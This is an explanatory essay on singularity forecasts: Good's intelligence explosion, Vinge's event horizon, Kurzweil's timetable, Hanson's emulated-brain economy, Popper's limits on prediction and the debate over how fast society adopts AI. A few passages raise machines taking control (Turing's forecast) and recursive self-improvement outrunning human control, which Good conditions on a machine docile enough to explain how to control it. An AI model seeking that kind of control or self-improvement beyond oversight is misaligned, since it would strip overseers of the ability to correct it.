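# How rapid growth in machine intelligence is expected to change society, and how such forecasts can be tested in advance

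## What do singularity proponents forecast, and what would it mean to test it in advance?

The technological Singularity is the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people drive progress so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. The word goes back to the 1950s. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of machines that design better machines. Vinge applied the word "singularity" to that idea, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave it a timetable and popularized it.

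All three expected clever machines to change jobs, governments, friendship and the length of life. A capability forecast is about what machines will be able to do, and a social forecast is about how people will live, work, relate or be governed as a result. Social forecasts are much harder to check. Anyone who waits until 2045 to see whether Kurzweil was right will learn the answer too late to use it, which is why there is interest in evidence that arrives earlier.

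### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for what happens next is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Later writers call it a superintelligence.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
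3. The new machines are better designers in their turn, and the loop repeats.
4. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and far more economical successor. He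 guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but no such machine had been built by then.

Step 2 is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether anyone can build the first machine and whether each generation improves on the last by enough to keep the loop going. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared the second condition to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. The total is 2 with *k* = 0.5 and 10 with *k* = 0.9. In both cases improvements lead to further improvements, but the process dies out before it becomes an explosion. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and only physical limits stop the growth. Good wrote that the explosion would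 "unquestionably" follow, which amounts to assuming that *k* exceeds 1.

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument for an academic audience, tracing it to Good in *The Singularity* (2010). In a talk on the same theme, he argued that AI would lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who described the talk for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Without definitions, nobody can check whether the world has moved from AI to AI+, and the condition about defeaters allows for almost any delay.

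More recent work divides the loop, which people in the industry call recursive self-improvement, into parts that an observer could watch separately. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays because each new round means training a new model. Chip production needs new factories and comes last. An explosion might therefore run on software alone, or it might stall until machines can also improve and manufacture the hardware.

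### Vinge's range and Kurzweil's timetable

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Interfaces might join people and computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. On that basis, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

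Vinge admitted that his case for what follows is an analogy. Animals adapt roughly at the pace of natural selection. People solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that minds running such experiments much faster still would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the lower animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent this. He thought each advance brought such a large economic and military advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

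Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), uses the same name for a different event, the merger of people with their machines. He bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months and rose about 11,200-fold after his 2005 book on the subject. These figures are consistent, since an 11,200-fold rise takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or about eighteen years.

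Kurzweil's timetable has two main dates, 2029 and 2045. He predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a strict Turing test, conversing by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He has a bet on this with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules the two of them wrote. He told Science Friday that he had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer that can do anything a human can do, for the same year. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through the capillaries in the late 2030s and link its top layer to artificial neurons in the cloud. He expects human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045. He still held to his forecast in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site itmania.hu.

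The curve records the price of computation, so it gives much more direct evidence about how much hardware people will be able to afford in 2045 than about whether they will want that hardware implanted in their brains.

### One word, three claims

Yudkowsky complained that writers mash different theories into "Singularity paste". He separated three of them, each with a modest core and a strong form.

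Kurzweil's theme is accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will happen next. The strong form adds that the curves of technological progress are smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. Good's theme is the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that minds that improve minds create a feedback loop, and the strong form adds that this loop will rapidly produce superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Vinge's theme is the event horizon. Its core claim is that a future with minds better than human ones will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong form adds that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a superior mind would take a mind at least as good.

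Yudkowsky noted that the three core claims support one another but their strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends a hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, assumes that those machines will not change the curve, which the strong explosion claim denies. That person is also predicting beyond the horizon, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Decades of steadily cheaper computing support accelerating change but don't show whether *k* is above 1. A true explosion would prove Kurzweil's timetable wrong because change would come faster than he forecast.

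### What a date refers to

A forecast must also define the event it dates. AGI usually means a system that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists about eight. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work. A stricter one requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by an economic or social change as large as the Industrial Revolution rather than by comparison with people, so a forecast of it is closer to a social forecast than to a forecast about machines.

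The same review, published in April 2026, separates three stages. A capability *exists* when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. *Deployment* comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate it. *Transformation* begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major labour impact until 2045. Both can be right if firms take fifteen years or more to reorganise around the machines, because the first forecast is about when a capability will exist and the second is about when it will transform work. In a survey cited in their review, AI researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the full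 automation of labour. Not all of this 69-year gap reflects a considered view that adoption will be slow, since the wording of such questions is known to shift answers by a decade or more. Even so, reporting either year as "when AI overtakes us" is misleading. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that adoption will be as slow as it was for earlier technologies, because software spreads quickly and capable machines might speed up their own adoption.

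### The social forecasts

The idea that machines might govern is older than the term "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control. The other forecasts range from friendship to immortality.

| Change | Who forecast it | What they expected |
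|---|---|---|
| Machines as companions | Kurzweil | People share real and virtual surroundings with human and AI friends |
| Machines as colleagues | Good; Vinge | Machines take on the hardest problems of science, and human scientists may take a back seat (Good); people and computers work as teams, in art and chess for example (Vinge) |
| Machines as rulers | Turing, in Muehlhauser; Good | Machines take control (Turing); American and Russian machines link up, a possible route to world government (Good) |
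| Merger | Kurzweil; Vinge | Brains connect to the cloud in the 2030s (Kurzweil); close interfaces make their users superhuman (Vinge) |
| The end of work | Good; Vinge | Efficient robots cause unemployment (Good); productive work shrinks to an ever smaller elite (Vinge) |
| Concentrated power | Vinge | Enhanced individuals form a "sinister elite"; governments may no longer need citizens, a remark he credits to the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler |
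| Longer lives | Good; Kurzweil; Vinge | Disease disappears and overpopulation follows (Good); science adds more than a year of life expectancy per year, for the health-conscious, from 2029–2035 (Kurzweil); immortality becomes achievable (Vinge) |

Few of these forecasts come with a rule for deciding whether they have come true. They don't specify, for example, how many people must count a machine as a friend, or how to tell that a government no longer needs its citizens. Kurzweil's forecast about ageing comes closest to being measurable. In 2024 he estimated that people who look after themselves were gaining up to four months of life expectancy per year, and he predicted that this would rise to a full year by the mid-2030s. Mortality tables should show at least part of such a rise before then. He is more optimistic than Vinge about work, expecting painful disruption and then such abundance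 that the main struggle left will be for purpose and meaning.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by how long skilled humans would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues cite its estimate of nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. AI also helps to build AI. In February 2026 OpenAI described one of its models as "instrumental in creating itself". Progress in the physical world is slower. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that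 a lung disease drug Insilico Medicine created with generative AI reached the first patient of a new trial only in September. The trial is to run for 52 weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared in December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders points out that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, and that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world.

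### What an advance test can and cannot do

An advance test can shift confidence in a forecast, but it cannot settle whether the forecast is true. It requires a prediction that rival forecasts disagree about and that can be checked before their final date. If Kurzweil and his critics both expect better chatbots next year, the arrival of better chatbots won't support either side over the other. Employment figures would be more useful if one side expected whole occupations to shrink within five years and the other expected employers to absorb the machines gradually. Vinge named some symptoms to watch for, such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs.

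Such evidence mainly supports claims about the stage it comes from. A machine that passes every examination shows that a capability exists. This gives some support to forecasts of transformation, which require that capability, but it doesn't show how firms, voters and courts will respond. And if the strong form of the event horizon is right, we can learn little about life after the singularity from anything we observe today.

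A forecaster's reputation can only partly substitute for testing the forecast. Superforecasters have exceptional measured records in forecasting tournaments, but they earned them mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. Nobody has a record of correct forecasts about the arrival of AGI, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues note that in one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured argument.

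People may also act on a forecast and so change the outcome. In the interview that Sanders describes, Altman said that governments will need to limit how intelligent AI models may become relative to people. If governments do so and no singularity has occurred by 2045, Good's loop might still have been feasible. A fair test would have to assess what would happen if nobody intervened.

Some of the disagreement is about personal identity rather than events. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reports both Kurzweil's view that merging with machines simply continues what humans have always done and the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that, after enough enhancement, the person who remains "may not even be you". Even if surgeons one day performed the merger on schedule and every measurement matched Kurzweil's predictions, the two would still disagree about whether the patient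 had survived.

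## Can anything be known about a society that contains minds greater than ours?

If Vinge is right that our models fail once superhuman minds exist, most long-range forecasts about society are useless, including several of his own. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called events beyond the Singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He accepted that long-term thinking is impractical in such a future and spent the rest of the talk on futures without a Singularity.

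### The unpredictability argument

Vinge never set the argument out formally, but it needs four steps:

1. People will create, or become, minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect.
2. Those minds will largely determine what happens next.
3. Nobody can foresee what a mind will do without being about as capable.
4. People today therefore cannot foresee what happens next.

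Step 3 is the doubtful one. Vinge supports it by comparing people with animals, but the step fails in simple cases. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict losing, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. The argument is therefore stronger for minds whose goals we don't know than for minds that are only cleverer than ours.

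The plausibility of step 3 also depends on how the new minds are superior. In 1993 Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind might run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years without reaching a single human insight. Step 3 is plausible for strong superhumanity but much less so for a fast human mind, since people already know a good deal about human motives.

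Anyone who accepts all four steps has to give up forecasting the society that follows, but Vinge kept forecasting it. He predicted that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that our notions of good and evil, which presuppose isolated and unchanging minds, would no longer fit. He also thought that an immortal whose mind never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. If he is right, some of his models still apply after the event that was supposed to make him discard them. His hope that people could set good initial conditions has the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in 1998 that nobody has a reason to try if nobody can know how present actions affect the outcome.

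People can test forecasts about the approach to the Singularity without understanding superhuman minds, because those minds do not exist yet. In 1993 Vinge wrote that if no Singularity were coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work. Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing since 2005 show no such levelling. In 2007 Vinge added other signs that no Singularity is coming: large automation projects collapse, buyers lose interest in faster chips that they can't exploit, and manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier is in sight.

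### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) without assuming any superhuman minds. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history develops by laws towards a fixed end, as in Marxism. His preface, as summarised in naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.

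Popper's reason for the second step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper found this argument convincing but did not consider it a proof. He later published a longer argument that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If that is correct, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

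Popper himself said that his argument rules out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the course of history. Economists can still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The philosopher Richard McDonough likewise concludes that Popper refuted certain forms of historicism, mainly those that claim to be scientific.

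The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his distinction between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, but human society is none of these. Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change. The falling price of computation is a trend, so a date for the Singularity extrapolated from it is a prophecy in Popper's sense.

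Popper's argument is weaker against forecasts of how fast knowledge will grow than against forecasts of what people will discover. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), points out that the costs of batteries and solar cells tend to follow a power law, in which each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about the same percentage. An analyst can use this pattern to forecast the price of a solar cell without knowing which discovery will lower it, although the pattern may break, as Popper would insist.

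### Insects, goldfish and competitors

Hal Finney, a programmer, examined the comparison with animals in a 1998 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Insects don't understand people, and probably don't understand anything, but their instincts embody a model of the world. Finney thought the fair question was whether that model predicts human behaviour in the terms that matter to the insect. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is useful because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have models no richer than this, and they have thrived around people. Finney concluded that people might predict simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding superhuman thought.

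This is a good reply to step 3, because it shows that useful prediction doesn't require an equal mind. It is less reassuring about our own position, because evolution shaped the butterfly's instincts over many encounters with large animals, while people have had no encounters with superhuman minds. The butterfly's instincts also don't warn it about insecticide, which may be a greater danger to it than the collector's net.

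Hanson, replying to Vinge in the same year, rejected the idea of a single ladder of intelligence. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they can't handle abstractions at all. People have general language and several sciences of the mind, and groups of people already manage systems that no member understands alone. (The two also disagreed about how fast change would come, which is a separate question.)

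One can also predict how a population will change without predicting what each member will do. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) applies this idea to "uploads", human minds transferred to computers. Suppose that uploads can copy themselves and that some want copies more than others do. Those that want copies more will make more of them, the copies will inherit the wish, and after enough generations most uploads will have it. Human generations are too long for such selection to keep up with economic change, but uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build their hardware. The reasoning applies however intelligent the minds are. It requires many competitors whose values persist in their copies, and it fails if one mind, or a sufficiently strong government, controls the copying.

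### *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the fullest attempt to describe a society after such a change. An em, or emulated brain, is a computer model of the cells and connections in a particular person's brain, made from a scan, that responds as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap within perhaps a century, that owners can copy them and run them at various speeds, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. He then applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation.

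An em that runs a thousand times faster than a person is only weakly superhuman in Vinge's terms. Hanson's book therefore does not answer the argument about strong superhumanity, and describes a society to which step 3 may not apply.

His best-known conclusion is that wages fall to near subsistence. The 1994 article derives it from the case of a contract lawyer who has become an upload:

1. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her.
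2. She agrees if the copy would find life worth living on a lawyer's wages, even after repaying a loan for its hardware.
3. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage.
4. She and her copies keep accepting such offers until the wage reaches the lowest income they will tolerate.

Even if most lawyers refuse to take part, a few willing ones can fill the market. In the book, Hanson estimates that about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, and about 1,000 useful tweaks that engineers can make to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. In a mailing-list message about overpopulation, Hanson added that different hardware would change the size and number of uploads but not this prediction.

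The mechanism doesn't depend on emulated brains. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard formula in which output is *Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, a tenfold rise in the number of workers with no change in capital cuts the wage by about 60%. If capital also rises tenfold, the wage stays the same. Hanson's result therefore requires labour to outgrow capital and technology. Cheap copying makes this likely, because investors will invest in copies rather than other machines as long as copies pay better.

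Wages might also rise before they fall. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines that at first take only the few jobs they do best, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later they replace people so widely that wages drop. If this model is right, rising wages in the early years would be poor evidence against a forecast that wages will eventually fall.

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, also uses the speed of light to predict where emulated minds, or ems, will live. He takes a tenth of a second as the fastest human reaction time, and people in a virtual meeting don't notice a delay shorter than that. Light can travel about 15,000 kilometres and back in that time, so people can meet across most of the Earth. For an em at a thousand times human speed the limit is 15 kilometres, and at sixteen million times it is about a metre.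 Hanson therefore expects fast ems to crowd into dense, expensive city centres while slower ones live further out.

Copying also lets a worker remember far less work than its copies did. Hanson imagines a plumber who starts each day by splitting into a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the other 22 hours off and remembers a leisurely life, although the copies together worked for 2,000 of the 2,022 hours they experienced that day. Hanson expects ems to see an ended copy as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember, rather than as someone who died. Many people would disagree, but employers would copy people who didn't mind ending this way.

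Ordinary humans cannot earn wages in this economy. Hanson expects those who own shares or land to get rich anyway, because the economy would double every few weeks. He compares them to today's retirees, whom others could kill and rob, but only by threatening the institutions that everyone else relies on. He concedes that the fate of humans, including all his present readers, is harder to predict because they are marginal to the em world.

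### Where the book is weakest

The assumption about the order of inventions looks wrong. Today's AI agents did not come from scanned brains, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. This weakens some of the forecast's conclusions more than others. In his 2012 talk, Hanson sorted his conclusions by the assumptions they depend on.

| Assumption | Conclusions | What could undo them |
|---|---|---|
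| A larger and richer world | Bigger organisations, more specialised work, more inequality | Lasting stagnation or collapse |
| Machines that do most human jobs and are easy to copy | Travel by data link, a population explosion among machines, falling wages | Worldwide control of copying |
| Emulated human brains | Workers who fall in love, argue and gossip; a few hundred people as the source of most workers | Other AI arriving first |

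Even if ems do come first, they probably would not resemble ordinary people. Hanson often reasons that because humans do something in a given situation, their copies will too. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy the most robot-like humans, selfless workaholics with hardly any personal life, and that most of Hanson's detailed predictions would then be roughly the opposite of what happened. Hanson does expect selection and predicts workaholics, but Caplan's objection still counts heavily against the chapters on love and friendship. It doesn't weaken the wage argument, since selfless workers would accept low pay even more readily.

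Competition might also remove the human element entirely. Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, in which he argues that an economy can gain efficiency by eliminating humans at each step until none are involved. Hanson answers in the book that brains are too complex for anyone to redesign much, and that the em economy would double many times before other software reached human level. Recent progress in AI weakens that answer. Alexander also doubted that competition reliably produces efficient institutions, an assumption that led the engineer John Watkins to predict in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

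The level of detail in Hanson's analysis, which includes two pages on how ems might swear, is itself a problem. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. Hanson modestly expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% overall. But he gave no rule for deciding when an analysis has been useful, so neither figure can be tested.

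Some of the disputes are about words. Hanson calls ems poor because their wages barely cover their running costs, although they never go hungry and spend their leisure in virtual luxury. Bayesian Investor, in *The Age of Em* (2016), finds it at least as reasonable to call them rich people with high living expenses. The ratio of wages to hardware costs would settle Hanson's forecast about pay but not whether to call ems poor.

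Hanson's forecast also covers a shorter period than its detail suggests. He estimates from the pattern of the foraging, farming and industrial eras that the em era would last only a year or two for human observers, though an em at the typical speed would live through a thousand years or more in that time. The estimate extends a trend with three data points, which is the kind of inference that Popper warned against.

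### Which forecasts survive

Forecasts about the approach to greater-than-human intelligence, and about the transition itself, are the easiest to defend, because what is already known about people and institutions still applies while people run most firms, courts and governments. These include Vinge's forecasts of human-computer teams and of machines taking increasingly high-level jobs, and the early stages of the unemployment that Good expected. Popper's argument still rules out predicting their dates by extrapolating from a trend.

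Forecasts that rest on general constraints can reach further if they state their conditions. "If owners can copy workers cheaply and nobody restricts copying, wages will approach the cost of a copy" is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. People could start to test it in any trade where software already replaces a particular kind of worker. The speed of light would limit long-distance meetings for any mind, although a strongly superhuman one might have no use for meetings. Such constraints narrow the possibilities without showing which one will occur. A passage on human history quoted in Washington Monthly similarly claims that we can identify what generates the range of options even where we can't make specific predictions.

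We have little basis for forecasting what strongly superhuman minds will want, enjoy or do with the people around them. Turing's forecast that machines will take control may come true, for example, but we cannot infer from competition or physics how they would govern. Kurzweil's picture of people sharing their lives with AI friends is reasonable as long as those people remain roughly as they are now. After the growth in intelligence he expects by 2045, he could infer little from what he knows of human friendship about what people want from each other.

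## Would society change as fast as its machines?

The easiest forecasts to defend are about the years before superhuman minds exist, but even these usually assume that society changes about as fast as its machines improve. If that assumption is wrong, Kurzweil's predictions about how people will live with the machines of 2029 could be off by a lifetime, even if he is right about the machines themselves.

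### Why proponents expect society to keep up

One reason is that faster thought should produce faster invention. Vinge based this on the speed of "what if" experiments. Finney added that computers can also run larger and more detailed simulations than a person can hold in mind.

Competition should then force people to use the inventions. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find this idea in Vinge's 1993 paper but not in his first statement of the Singularity ten years earlier. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a modern version that they call the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, once AI does most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so a small lead keeps growing and a government that waits for proof may never catch up.

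Finally, capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that such systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve problems that delay their deployment. Unlike a new lathe, a sufficiently capable AI system could train its operator and redraft the factory's procedures.

If only invention sped up, new ideas would accumulate faster than people could put them to use. Competition speeds up adoption where a rival can gain by moving first, which is more true of armies than of primary schools. AI would differ from steam and electricity if it could deploy itself, but this would require systems that can reorganise a workplace as well as do the tasks in it.

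### Hanson and Finney on speed

In the 1998 mailing-list discussion, Hanson understood Vinge to claim that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, and he checked this against economic growth. Growth accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although the human brain got no faster. Over the next century, computers became enormously faster, but growth hardly sped up.

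Finney replied that computers may have to pass a threshold before they matter. Suppose that all human brains together supply 100 units of problem-solving, and that computers supply 1 unit, which doubles every two years. The total rises only from 101 to 132 in the first ten years, but reaches 1,124 after twenty. Both Finney and Hanson would therefore expect a long period in which processors get faster with little visible effect, so observing one can't show which of them is right. Finney thought that computers might dominate the total within a few decades if their problem-solving methods were as good as people's.

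Hanson's evidence of acceleration before computers is harder to answer. Something other than processor speed, perhaps farming or trade, must have driven that acceleration, although faster processors could still add to it. Hanson also doubted that crossing the threshold would lead to what Vinge described. If computers came to dominate and kept improving at the usual rate, the economy might double every two years, which would be extraordinary but perhaps still too slow for a Singularity.

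Finney then suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. He added that shear strain in materials often ends in a sudden break. If he was right, a single date for "when society changes" would be misleading, because some people could adopt new ideas decades before their neighbours.

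Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way. He said there had always been many more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had always been a limit. Management researchers have found a similar limit inside firms. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) reviews this work, including Everett Rogers's finding that most failures come after the decision to adopt a technology, while people are trying to make it work. It also describes "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. Firms differ in this ability, so two of them can buy access to the same AI model and get very different results.

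### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the point about absorption into a general account of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect its large effects on the economy and society to take decades, and expect people and institutions to shape those effects. They also count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They reject technological determinism, the view that a technology by itself settles how society will change.

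Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same argument, divides the route from laboratory to society into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Models can do things that they can't do reliably |
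| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn; errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Later stages also hold back earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which date back some twenty years. AlphaZero could practise inside a computer, but Waymo had to test each improvement in painstaking trials on real roads, so the technology could advance only as fast as it could be used carefully.

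Institutions can take a long time to change even when a technology is proven. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also write that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model nor a breakthrough the next day should affect whether people agree with them, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. This position is consistent, but most of the evidence for or against it must come from adoption and adaptation, the last stages to produce any. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

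Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) as an answer to two questions: how transformative AI could be, and how much the bottlenecks outside the technology matter. Determinists, they write, take the first question seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself. People at the opposite extreme treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

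Kapoor and colleagues want to take both questions seriously. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether regulators could safely make the trials faster, perhaps with more testing in computer simulations. A forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on whether anyone removes such obstacles. The restatement also gives self-improvement more attention than the 2025 guide did. It predicts that capabilities will keep rising quickly and describes plans to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

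### Who sets the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence the tools that institutions use to predict crime, insurance claims or illness. Most of these rely on statistical methods that are decades old, and one newer tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that these institutions are the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital has to buy, install and approve a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone.

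The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors use AI. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors. With a gap this large, it is risky to rely on any single figure for "doctors who use AI".

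AI Futures Project's own scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use the technology. They could use it to build better systems, which might then help to reduce bureaucracy elsewhere. If this is right, forecasts about military power could come true while most firms are still running pilot projects. Forecasts about friendship or ordinary work can come true only if most people change their habits. Bold users also set the pace only where the rules let them gain an advantage. For example, a drug company can't overtake its rivals by skipping legally required trials.

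Another reply, in the essay *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That is fair, since change that starts slowly can speed up later. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence against rapid change later, unless those who predict rapid change say in advance how much adoption they expect by a given year.

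### Electricity, smartphones and chatbots

Past technologies spread at very different speeds. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Building power lines was only part of the delay. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to turn the shafts that a steam engine had turned, and gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories.

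According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), personal computers took nearly two decades to reach moderate use worldwide. Smartphones spread faster, helped by mobile networks that already existed. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and within ten years most American adults owned a smartphone. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, needs even less preparation because people can use it on devices they already own.

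Society may also be getting better at absorbing technology. An article published by the IMF (2025) finds that the productivity gains from computing and communications were larger and came faster than the early gains from steam. The "decades" in the diffusion argument are therefore not fixed. Still, this improvement took two centuries, and a singularity would require a much larger one within a few years.

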